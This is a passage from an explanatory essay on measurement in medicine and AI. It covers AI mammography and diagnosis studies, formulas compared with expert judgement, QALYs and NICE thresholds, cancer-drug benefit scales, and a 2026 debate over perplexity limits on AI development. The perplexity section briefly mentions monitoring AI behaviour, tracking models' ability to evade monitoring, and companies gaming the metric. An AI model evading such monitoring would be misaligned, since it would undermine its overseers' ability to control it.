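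Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women then have treatment for nothing. The trial's main endpoint was therefore interval cancers, those that appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*, report the results:

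| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial was designed to test whether AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. This is useful for a health service short of radiologists, but it does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

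The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because AI found 76 more cancers at screening but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the 76 extra cancers would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. Most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next mammogram. Some may be dangerous tumours caught two years early and others may be harmless. Only later screening rounds can show how many there are of each.

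The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would require many more years and probably more women, and it tested a single AI system in one country. Still, interval cancers, a measure with no equivalent in the colonoscopy trials, are a far better surrogate for deaths than the number of cancers found, because a screening programme cannot reduce them just by diagnosing more harmless tumours.

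### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, a proposal to slow AI development raised the question of which metric AI companies should track. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He regards training a better predictor as the main source of progress in AI.

Suppose that a model reads a sentence and gives the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p:

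(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower loss. The measurement uses the model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text, and before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

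OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that they not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

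Perplexity is a continuous measure, and it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become too easy to be informative. But it doesn't measure what a model can do or how dangerous it is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

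His first objection is that loss misses everything models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, reproduces figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, although o3 was more capable. At the earlier rate of progress, a gain in prediction of that size would have taken more than a year. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Under a limit based on loss, these three would have counted as equally advanced, and GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3.

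The second objection is that a company can alter a model's measured perplexity by changing what it trains on or how it formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words that appear in the test text. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

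Kaplan's third objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous route. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that unused discoveries would pile up and might leak, or allow a sudden jump once the limit was lifted.

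The first objection describes a case of the McNamara fallacy, because the measure leaves something out whether or not a limit exists. The other two are predictions based on Goodhart's law, and nobody can test them until companies adopt a limit. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining and comparing companies as difficulties, and he proposed using other measurements as well. The objections are therefore stronger against a limit on perplexity alone than against what he wrote.

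Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores overall rose by 13.3. This suggests that a limit on perplexity would slow progress, but by about half at most. The effect could be smaller because the estimate comes from a period without a limit, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would have more money and staff for everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

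*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the recent acceleration in OpenAI's figures is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Ord is concerned that newer models train on more code, so a test that uses code would favour them. In Ivanov's sample, the choice between code and ordinary web text made little difference, which weakens the objection, but OpenAI's figures could still be affected.

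Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults because they think a rough standard that companies can amend is better than none. According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. These are closer to the dangers that worry both companies but harder to measure. An index of general capability usually combines benchmark scores, so it would have the same kinds of flaws that METR and OpenAI found in the coding tests.

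## Comparisons of formulas with expert judgement

In most direct comparisons, experienced people have predicted no better than a simple formula, and often worse. The strongest objection to invoking the McNamara fallacy is therefore that people who set numbers aside in favour of judgement, such as doctors who distrust a score, may make worse decisions.

### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of two ways of combining information about people gives better predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes both. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation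 always turns the same facts into the same prediction.

Meehl asked how to combine facts rather than collect them. A formula can use subjective information as long as someone records it. For example, an interviewer's impression of a patient can be entered as a rating from 1 to 5.

For a fair comparison, the expert and the formula must predict the same outcome for the same people, and the expert must have at least the facts that the formula uses. Researchers must also test the formula on new cases, because any equation fits the cases used to derive it better than it fits others. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, which Meehl reviewed, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students. An equation predicted the same grades from school rank and an aptitude test. The counsellors had both, along with further test results and an interview with each student. Their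 predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the equation.

Meehl found only about 20 such comparisons. By 2000, William Grove and colleagues were able to combine 136 in a meta-analysis of predictions about health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, for example right in 66 cases out of 100 instead of 60. By the meta-analysis's main count, the formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were clearly better in 8. Other analyses of the data put the experts ahead in up to 16% of studies. The studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common, though in some the experts had more information than the formula. Greater experience did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview data.

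In nearly half of the studies, formulas and experts were about equally accurate. The argument for a formula in those cases is that it is cheaper and more consistent. A hospital that prefers its doctors' judgement loses little accuracy.

Grove and Meehl defend applying group statistics to individuals against clinicians who object that a doctor treats one person rather than a group. They give the example of a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die from it. The patient would have good reason to be annoyed if the physician replied that percentages were irrelevant because the patient was unique. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove (2005) considers this defence one of Meehl's lasting contributions.

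### Adding up a few facts

The formula does not have to be a good one. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a model "proper" if a statistical method chose the best weight for each fact, and "improper" if the weights came from somewhere else. The simplest improper model gives every fact the same weight. Someone chooses the relevant facts, decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, converts each to a common scale (standard deviations from the average), and adds them up.

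Dawes compared the correlations between predictions and outcomes in several sets of data, including these three:

| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Statistical weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

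Equal weights did better than statistical weights in the last two rows. Each of these data sets covered only about 100 students, so the statistical weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample. The data set in the first row covered 861 patients, enough to estimate the weights well.

Equal weights lose little accuracy because facts that predict the same outcome are usually correlated. If one fact deserves twice the weight of another and the correlation between them is 0.3, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.97 with the ideal one.

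Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's most extreme example, a formula for marital happiness that subtracts the number of arguments from the number of times a couple has sex. In one set of data, the formula classified 40 of 42 couples correctly, giving all 12 unhappy couples a negative score and 28 of the 30 happy couples a positive one. Small later studies had similar results. The order of the questions matters, however, as one woman who counted first decided to file for divorce.

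These results support formulas but also show that people must choose what a formula counts. Someone has to know that arguments and sex are worth counting, because an equally weighted sum of irrelevant facts would predict nothing.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should ignore the equation. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but we can be certain of both the break and its effect. In medicine, a formula might recommend a blood thinner for a patient with a high risk of stroke, but a doctor should overrule it if the patient had a brain haemorrhage yesterday.

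Experts tend to see too many exceptions to a formula. If a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 of 100 cases, an expert who overrules it in 10 cases chosen at random will, on average, correct 2 errors and introduce 8. Overruling improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks, although it is wrong in only a fifth of all cases. A recent haemorrhage easily meets that standard, but an impression that the patient is robust probably does not.

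### Doctors' tests for heart attack

Comparing a formula with an expert requires knowing what happened to each person, but the expert's own decision often determines whether anyone finds out. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, discuss parole in Pennsylvania, where an interviewer's ratings of prisoners were almost unrelated to whether they got into trouble within a year of release. A formula based on the type of offence, past convictions and behaviour in prison had a modest correlation of 0.22 with that outcome. But researchers could follow only the prisoners the board had released, usually on the interviewer's advice. The interviewer may have been good at spotting the most dangerous prisoners, who were left out of the comparison because they stayed in prison.

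Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors test for heart attack. The tests are expensive, and some carry risks. Obermeyer's slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, put the share of wasted tests at up to 90%, yet missed heart attacks are still the leading malpractice claim. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on hospital records to predict whether a test would reveal a blockage that doctors then treated, and compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions.

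Only tested patients had a result on record. Doctors had tested many patients to whom the model gave a low risk score, and these tests rarely led to treatment. It would have been wrong to assume that untested patients resembled tested patients with the same score, because the doctor might have seen something reassuring that was not in the records.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways. First, they looked at events that appear in the records whether or not a patient was tested, such as a later heart attack or death within 30 days. Untested high-risk patients had adverse events at rates above the level at which clinical guidelines advise testing. If doctors had had good reasons for not testing these patients, few of them should have come to harm. The analysis excluded patients whom doctors might have left untested for other reasons, such as very poor health.

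Staff on some emergency shifts tested more patients than staff on others. Patients do not choose when to arrive according to who is on duty, so their assignment to shifts is roughly random. High-risk patients did better if they arrived during a shift with more testing, while low-risk patients gained no clear benefit.

Doctors were therefore both overtesting and undertesting. Payment for each test could explain only the overtesting, and a policy that just discouraged testing would probably also deter doctors from testing some patients who need it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. This is compatible with Dawes's finding that very simple sums did well, because he had few cases and a complicated formula would have learned from noise. Hospital records, however, cover enough visits for a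 model to learn combinations of symptoms and history that no doctor could keep in mind.

The study used past records, so it does not show that doctors with access to the model would make better decisions. Testing that would require a trial.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

The newest comparisons use language models, which can read a whole case rather than a few numbers. On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft AI announced the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one language model plays five doctors. Among other things, these doctors keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis and object to unnecessary expense.

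The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published the 304 hard cases as teaching puzzles. The physician or AI system gets a summary of two or three sentences and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. One language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals only the information requested. Another scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct.

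With this method, a well-chosen question can lead to the right diagnosis at a lower cost. In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and gave the wrong diagnosis after tests costing $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

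EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results from the *Science* version:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference works | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. This result matters more for ordinary medicine, because generalists are not expected to solve cases chosen for their difficulty. The physicians worked alone, although in practice they could consult a specialist. Access to reference works raised their score by 14 points, so consulting colleagues might have narrowed the gap further.

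The study also differs from the comparisons Meehl had in mind because the physicians and the system chose which facts to collect. Their scores therefore reflect which questions they asked as well as how well they combined the answers.

A simulated case leaves out much of what happens between a doctor and a patient, including the patient's face, smell and tone of voice. The gatekeeper answers every question accurately and in clinical language, whereas the people in the Oxford chatbot study often failed to mention important symptoms. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a plausible but fictional result. Nori and colleagues explain that replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was the wrong one to order.

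None of the patients in the hard cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so these cases cannot show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. The benchmark uses the price of tests as a proxy for their other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time, but a cheap test can be painful or too slow to help in an emergency. Most importantly, nobody receives treatment, so the scores don't measure whether patients would live longer or feel better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date.

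Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). The model was correct or close in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The gap is smaller than in Microsoft's simulations, although the cases and the grading differed. The records already contained what hospital staff had found when they examined the patients.

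### McNamara's and Hubbard's defence of measurement

McNamara defended quantification in a 1967 speech at Millsaps College in Mississippi. He conceded that graphs and percentages cannot capture every human situation, but argued that people can reason about all of reality, and that failing to quantify what can be quantified means accepting "something less than the full range of reason". This view is more modest than the fallacy named after him, because it allows that some things cannot be measured and does not imply that they are unimportant.

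Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, argues in *How to Measure Anything* (2007) that even so-called intangibles can be measured. Hubbard reasons that if something matters, it must make a difference that someone could detect. If people can detect it, they can detect more or less of it, and that is enough for a measurement. Hubbard defines measurement as a reduction in uncertainty, expressed as a quantity, so a measurement does not have to be exact.

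A few observations can be enough. Suppose that a manager has no idea how long patients on a ward wait for pain relief, and asks five chosen at random. The chance that all five waited longer than the median is (1/2)⁵, and the chance that all five waited less is the same. The median therefore lies between the shortest and longest of the five waits with a probability of:

1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 93.75%

If the answers range from 20 to 70 minutes, the manager has learned something useful in an afternoon.

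Hubbard also complains that organisations tend to measure what is familiar and neglect the quantities that would most improve a decision. This is close to Yankelovich's first step, but Hubbard proposes measuring the neglected quantities rather than leaving them to judgement.

The argument works well against the claim that pain or dignity cannot be measured, since patients can rate both. It is less convincing as a reason to think the ratings capture what matters. The grades American advisers gave South Vietnamese hamlets contained some information, but they were a poor guide to what villagers thought. More observations also cannot settle how much dignity is worth giving up for an extra month of life.

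### Which outcome the comparisons count

Meehl's successors compared predictions with recorded outcomes. Their studies show that formulas predict those outcomes well, but not that those outcomes are the right ones to predict. Sarbin's equation predicted grades at least as well as the counsellors did, but a university can't tell from this result whether it should select students for their expected grades.

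Comparing judges on the wrong outcome can make the better one look worse. In the care-management example, patient B was sicker than patient C but cost less. A nurse who ranked B above C would be right about who needed help, but researchers who used cost as the outcome would count that ranking as a mistake and conclude that the formula was better. Obermeyer raises the same problem for heart attacks. A heart attack is a blockage that kills heart muscle, but a developer has to choose something in the data to represent it, such as a blood test or a change in the heart's electrical trace, and these do not always identify the same patients.

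This reply is much weaker when the outcome matters directly to patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted deaths, which a doctor cannot dismiss as a mere proxy. It is also unknown whether experts are good at judging what the records omit, because nobody has scored them on it. In the 2019 audit of the cost-based tool, doctors could correct the tool's choices but changed little.

People can also decide what matters and leave the arithmetic to a formula. Dawes describes a dispute in 1970s Denver, where the police wanted bullets that stopped attackers more effectively and their opponents feared worse injuries. Researchers asked officials and citizens how much weight to give to stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on all three. Using equal weights, the researchers found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing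 one and was less likely to cause serious injury.

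## Value-based assessment of treatments and care

Value-based assessment in medicine aims to state openly how much each effect counts, as the Denver researchers did with bullets. People use the phrase in at least four ways. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, defines value as the health outcomes achieved per unit of cost. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on which medicines to fund, proposed a "value-based assessment" that gave extra weight to some illnesses. Cancer specialists publish scales for grading how much a drug helps patients, usually without considering its price. American insurers use "value-based payment", in which the amount hospitals and doctors receive depends on their measured quality and spending. A very expensive drug that adds years of life could get the top grade on a benefit scale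 and still fail NICE's test.

In *What Is Value in Health Care?* (2010), Porter argues that hospitals should measure outcomes for each medical condition over the whole course of care. After a hip replacement, these would include whether the patient survived and can walk, how long and painful the recovery was, and how many years the new joint lasted. These are much better measures than the number of operations performed. But Porter accepts that no single outcome captures the results of care, so value can't be calculated as a single ratio of outcomes to cost until someone decides how much each outcome counts.

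### What a QALY counts

The most widely used measure in value-based assessment is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. Suppose a cancer drug costs £20,000 and delays progression by three months without lengthening life. During those months, it raises the patient's quality weight from 0.65 to 0.75.

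QALYs gained = (0.75 − 0.65) × 0.25 years = 0.025

cost per QALY = £20,000 / 0.025 = £800,000

This drug would count as a success in a trial that measured progression-free survival, the disputed endpoint in many cancer trials. To bring the cost down to £35,000 per QALY, the company would have to cut the price to £875. If the drug also added three months of life at a quality weight of 0.65, it would provide 0.1875 QALYs in total, at a cost of about £107,000 per QALY at the original price.

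The weights usually come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. As NICE explains, patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the views of the general public then turns the five answers into a single weight. In one common method, interviewers ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given condition. An answer of seven gives the condition a weight of 0.7. Conditions that people consider worse than death have negative weights.

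QALYs also make it possible to compare the two cancer drugs from the first section, one adding three months of life in bed and the other two months out of it. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the first drug gains 0.075 QALYs and the second gains 0.117. The first drug would be better only if life in bed had a weight above 0.47. People may disagree about the weight, but the calculation makes their disagreement explicit.

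NICE also avoids a problem with Porter's ratio by comparing a treatment's extra benefit with its extra cost. Suppose one treatment gains 1 QALY for £1,000 and another gains 2 QALYs for £10,000. The first produces five times as many QALYs per pound, but a patient who receives it misses out on a second QALY that would have cost only £9,000 more.

### NICE's 2014 proposal and the current threshold

From 2009, NICE could recommend drugs costing up to roughly £50,000 per QALY, compared with its usual limit of £30,000, if they lengthened the lives of people expected to die within about two years. Critics asked why a year of life should be worth more to someone dying of cancer than to someone with a severe illness that kills more slowly.

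In March 2014 NICE consulted on replacing this rule with a value-based assessment that gave extra weight to the proportion of their remaining QALYs that patients lose to an illness and to the number they lose. The combined weight could not exceed 2.5. Many respondents objected to counting the number lost because it favours younger people, who have more years to lose. There was no agreement on an alternative, so in September NICE dropped the plan and kept the end-of-life rule.

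NICE revived much of the idea in 2022, when it replaced the end-of-life rule with severity weights. Each QALY gained now counts as 1.2 if patients lose at least 85% of their expected QALYs, or at least 12 QALYs, and as 1.7 if they lose at least 95%, or at least 18. The figures below are invented.

| Patient | QALYs expected without the illness | QALYs expected with it | QALYs lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
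| Aged 70, heart disease | 10 | 5 | 5 (50%) | 1 |
| Aged 70, advanced cancer | 10 | 1 | 9 (90%) | 1.2 |
| Aged 70, very aggressive cancer | 10 | 0.4 | 9.6 (96%) | 1.7 |
| Aged 30, long-term illness | 40 | 24 | 16 (40%) | 1.2 |

Even with the highest weight, the drug that delayed progression by three months would cost about £470,000 per QALY.

NICE's standard threshold rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that, under the old range, a drug had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY for routine approval. Between £20,000 and £30,000, a committee also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 the drug did not count as cost-effective. For very rare diseases, the range is £100,000–£300,000. NICE already recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the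 new threshold to add three to five.

The government announced the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), a report from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body. The increase did not follow from any new finding about what a QALY is worth. Ministers also gave themselves a limited power to set the threshold, according to the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*.

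A higher threshold helps patients who need new drugs, but paying for those drugs takes money from other care. Karl Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of additional spending on its existing services. On that estimate, £1 million spent on a drug at £35,000 per QALY gains about 29 QALYs and displaces care that would have gained about 77. The patients who lose out are easy to overlook because nobody knows who they are. The £13,000 estimate is uncertain and uses old prices.

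NICE is also planning to change the weights. It prefers a version of the EQ-5D with five answers to each question instead of three, and has to consult before adopting the new British weights for it. The consultation includes estimates of how the switch would affect the QALYs gained and the number of treatments that qualify for a severity weight. A drug could therefore be judged better or worse value without any change in what it does for patients, much as more thorough coding can change a hospital's mortality ratio.

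### Grading the benefit of cancer drugs

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) has published its Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale since 2015. ESMO grades treatments that might cure a cancer from A to C, and other treatments from 5 to 1. Grades A, B, 5 and 4 indicate a substantial benefit. The World Health Organization uses these grades to screen cancer drugs for its list of essential medicines, and several countries use them when deciding what to fund.

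For a drug that is unlikely to cure, the grade in the current version, 2.0, depends on three steps:

1. Assessors choose a form according to the trial's main endpoint and how long the control group typically survived or went without progression.
2. They give a preliminary grade based on the hazard ratio and the number of months gained. To qualify for a high grade on progression-free survival, the lower end of the hazard ratio's 95% confidence interval must be below 0.65, and the gain in the median must reach a set minimum.
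3. They add a point if quality of life improved. They may subtract one from a grade based on progression-free survival if mature data show no survival advantage and there is no meaningful gain in quality of life.

The scale's highest possible grade is 5 for a trial that measured overall survival and 4 for one that measured progression-free survival, so it counts progression-free survival as evidence but gives it less weight.

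Using the lower end of the interval gives small trials an advantage. Suppose two drugs both have a hazard ratio of 0.78 for progression. A drug whose large trial gives an interval from 0.70 to 0.87 fails the test, while one whose smaller trial gives an interval from 0.62 to 0.98 passes, although the evidence for it is weaker. Requiring a minimum gain in months limits this problem but does not remove it.

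An example in ESMO's guide shows how much the adjustments can matter. Olaparib is added to bevacizumab as a maintenance treatment for ovarian cancers that are poor at repairing their DNA. In patients with these cancers, it increased median progression-free survival from 17.7 to 37.2 months. ESMO nevertheless gave it a grade of 1, citing more serious side effects, no improvement in quality of life and no significant gain in overall survival. But the trial also included patients whose cancers did not have this weakness. Among patients whose cancers did, Isabelle Ray-Coquard and colleagues (2023) found that 65.5% were alive after five years with olaparib, compared with 48.4% without it. The trial was not designed to test survival in this group separately, so ESMO's caution is reasonable, but a patient who saw only the grade would miss important information.

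Some drugs for advanced liver cancer, which Mauro and Serra-Burriel (2025), in *ESMO-MCBS v2.0*, use to assess the scale, show how much the quality-of-life evidence matters:

| Treatment | Gain in median survival | Hazard ratio for death | Quality of life | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atezolizumab and bevacizumab | 5.8 months | 0.66 | Slower decline | 5 |
| Durvalumab and tremelimumab | 2.6 months | 0.78 | Slower decline | 5 |
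| Regorafenib | 2.8 months | 0.63 | Data did not qualify | 3 |
| Ramucirumab | 1.2 months | 0.71 | No benefit | 1 |

Durvalumab and tremelimumab scored 5 partly because survival after three years was 10.9 percentage points higher. Regorafenib increased median survival slightly more, but its trial did not produce quality-of-life data that ESMO would accept. Regorafenib's score of 3 therefore reflects what the researchers measured as well as what the drug did. It scored 4 under the previous version of the scale.

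In *ESMO-magnitude of clinical benefit scale version 2.0 (ESMO-MCBS v2.0)*, Cherny, Oosting and colleagues report that the revision changed the scores of 13.6% of the studies they evaluated, mostly downwards. The revision also added notes about acute and lasting side effects to the grades of potentially curative treatments, without lowering the grades. Sjoukje Oosting, who chairs the working group, said in *The updated ESMO-MCBS captures the evolving treatment landscape and patient priorities* (ESMO Daily Reporter) that these notes let patients decide whether the side effects are worth a better chance of cure. Two patients with the same information may reasonably choose differently, and a single score would hide that choice.

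Mauro and Serra-Burriel object that the scale relies on hazard ratios, which can mislead when a drug's effect changes over time. Immunotherapy, for example, often has little effect at first and a large one later. They prefer to compare the average time patients live within a set period, such as three years. They also want clearer rules for trials in which many patients drop out or switch to the new drug.

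The American Society of Clinical Oncology's scale gives points instead of grades. *What determines value?* describes the calculation. The main part is (1 − hazard ratio) × 100 for overall survival. If the survival data are immature, assessors use progression-free survival instead and multiply the result by 0.8. If those data are unavailable, they use the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank, multiplied by 0.7. They then adjust for side effects and add bonus points for benefits such as better quality of life.

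Multiplying by 0.8 reduces the score too little to work as a penalty for using a surrogate. The example drug in the section on drug trials, with hazard ratios of 0.5 for progression and about 0.83 for death, would score 40 points while the survival data were immature and 17 once they were complete. A drug that shrank tumours in 60% of patients would score 42 before anyone knew whether it delayed progression. A company could therefore get a higher score by publishing early, before better evidence could lower it.

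### Asking patients about their symptoms

If neglecting what patients feel is a serious error, correcting it should help them. Doctors miss up to half of the symptoms that patients have during treatment for advanced cancer. *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* (Basch, Deal and colleagues, 2017) reports on 766 people who started chemotherapy for advanced cancer at a New York hospital between 2007 and 2011. The researchers randomly assigned some to report 12 common symptoms through a website, at and between appointments. A nurse received an email if a symptom was severe or getting worse. The others discussed symptoms at appointments and could phone the clinic in between.

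In *Remote Oncology Care*, quality of life had improved after six months in 34% of the patients who reported symptoms online and 18% of the others. The patients who reported symptoms were also less likely to visit an emergency department (34% compared with 41%). Over the first year, they had an average of 8.7 quality-adjusted months of life, compared with 8.0 for the others. That gain is about 0.06 QALYs, so at NICE's upper threshold of £35,000 per QALY, the NHS could justify spending about £2,000 per patient on such a system.

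More surprisingly, median survival was 31.2 months with symptom reporting and 26.0 months without it. Nurses responded to 77% of the alerts with an action such as changing a drug or giving advice, and patients who reported symptoms stayed on chemotherapy for almost two months longer. Both could plausibly extend life. But the trial took place at one leading cancer centre, and the researchers did not decide to analyse survival until after the trial had begun.

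A larger trial, PRO-TECT, made survival its main outcome. Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025), in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, randomly assigned 52 American cancer practices to weekly symptom surveys or usual care, with 1,191 patients in total. Survival was practically the same in both groups (a hazard ratio of 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.17). Other results favoured the surveys:

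| Outcome | Symptom surveys | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after two years | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Emergency visits per patient in the first year | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Median time until physical function declined | 12.6 months | 8.5 months |
| Median time until symptoms got worse | 12.7 months | 9.9 months |
| Median time until quality of life declined | 15.6 months | 12.2 months |

The two-year survival figures come from Oncology Nursing News' *PRO-TECT Trial Shows That ePROs May Be Feasibly Implemented*.

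The two trials are less contradictory than they seem, because PRO-TECT's results are consistent with a reduction in deaths of up to 17%, the estimate from the New York trial. Averaging the two results gives a reduction of about 9%, with a confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 2% increase. Symptom reporting may therefore lengthen life slightly, but the evidence is too uncertain to rely on.

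Basch and colleagues conclude that future trials should focus on symptoms, function and emergency visits instead of deaths. The argument is sound because feeling well for longer matters to patients even if they don't live longer, although it is convenient to propose this after the main outcome has shown no effect. The main weakness of the evidence is that patients knew which group they were in, and those who had regular contact with the clinic may have rated their health more favourably. The reduction in emergency visits is harder to explain this way.

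A German trial of 924 women with advanced breast cancer tested weekly smartphone questionnaires, with a call from a nurse within 48 hours if the answers got worse. Karsten, Gebert and colleagues chose fatigue as the main outcome in *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*. After six months, fatigue was 5.4 points lower and physical function 4.0 points higher in the questionnaire group, both differences large enough for patients to notice, according to Targeted Oncology (2026). However, ReachMD notes that these women were already less tired at the start. Citing a conference presentation, Healio's *Alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring improves breast cancer symptom control* (2025) also reports a 29% lower risk of death. After PRO-TECT, this result needs confirmation from a trial designed to measure survival.

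### Paying hospitals and doctors for value

In October 2012, Medicare began to penalise hospitals for readmissions and also started the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program. Under the program, Medicare holds back a share of hospitals' payments, at first 1% and later 2%, and redistributes the money according to their scores. The scores have covered death rates, safety, patient surveys and spending, so the program is closer to rewarding value than one that only counts completed tasks.

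The programme seems to have achieved little. Jose Figueroa and colleagues (2016) compared deaths within 30 days of admission for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia in participating and exempt hospitals. Death rates were falling in both groups before the programme and fell more slowly afterwards, with no significant difference between the groups. Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2017) found no improvement in the process of care or in patients' experience. Deaths from pneumonia fell relative to those in the comparison hospitals, but deaths from heart attack and heart failure did not. The exempt hospitals were mostly small and rural, so neither study had an ideal comparison group, but a large benefit would probably have been visible.

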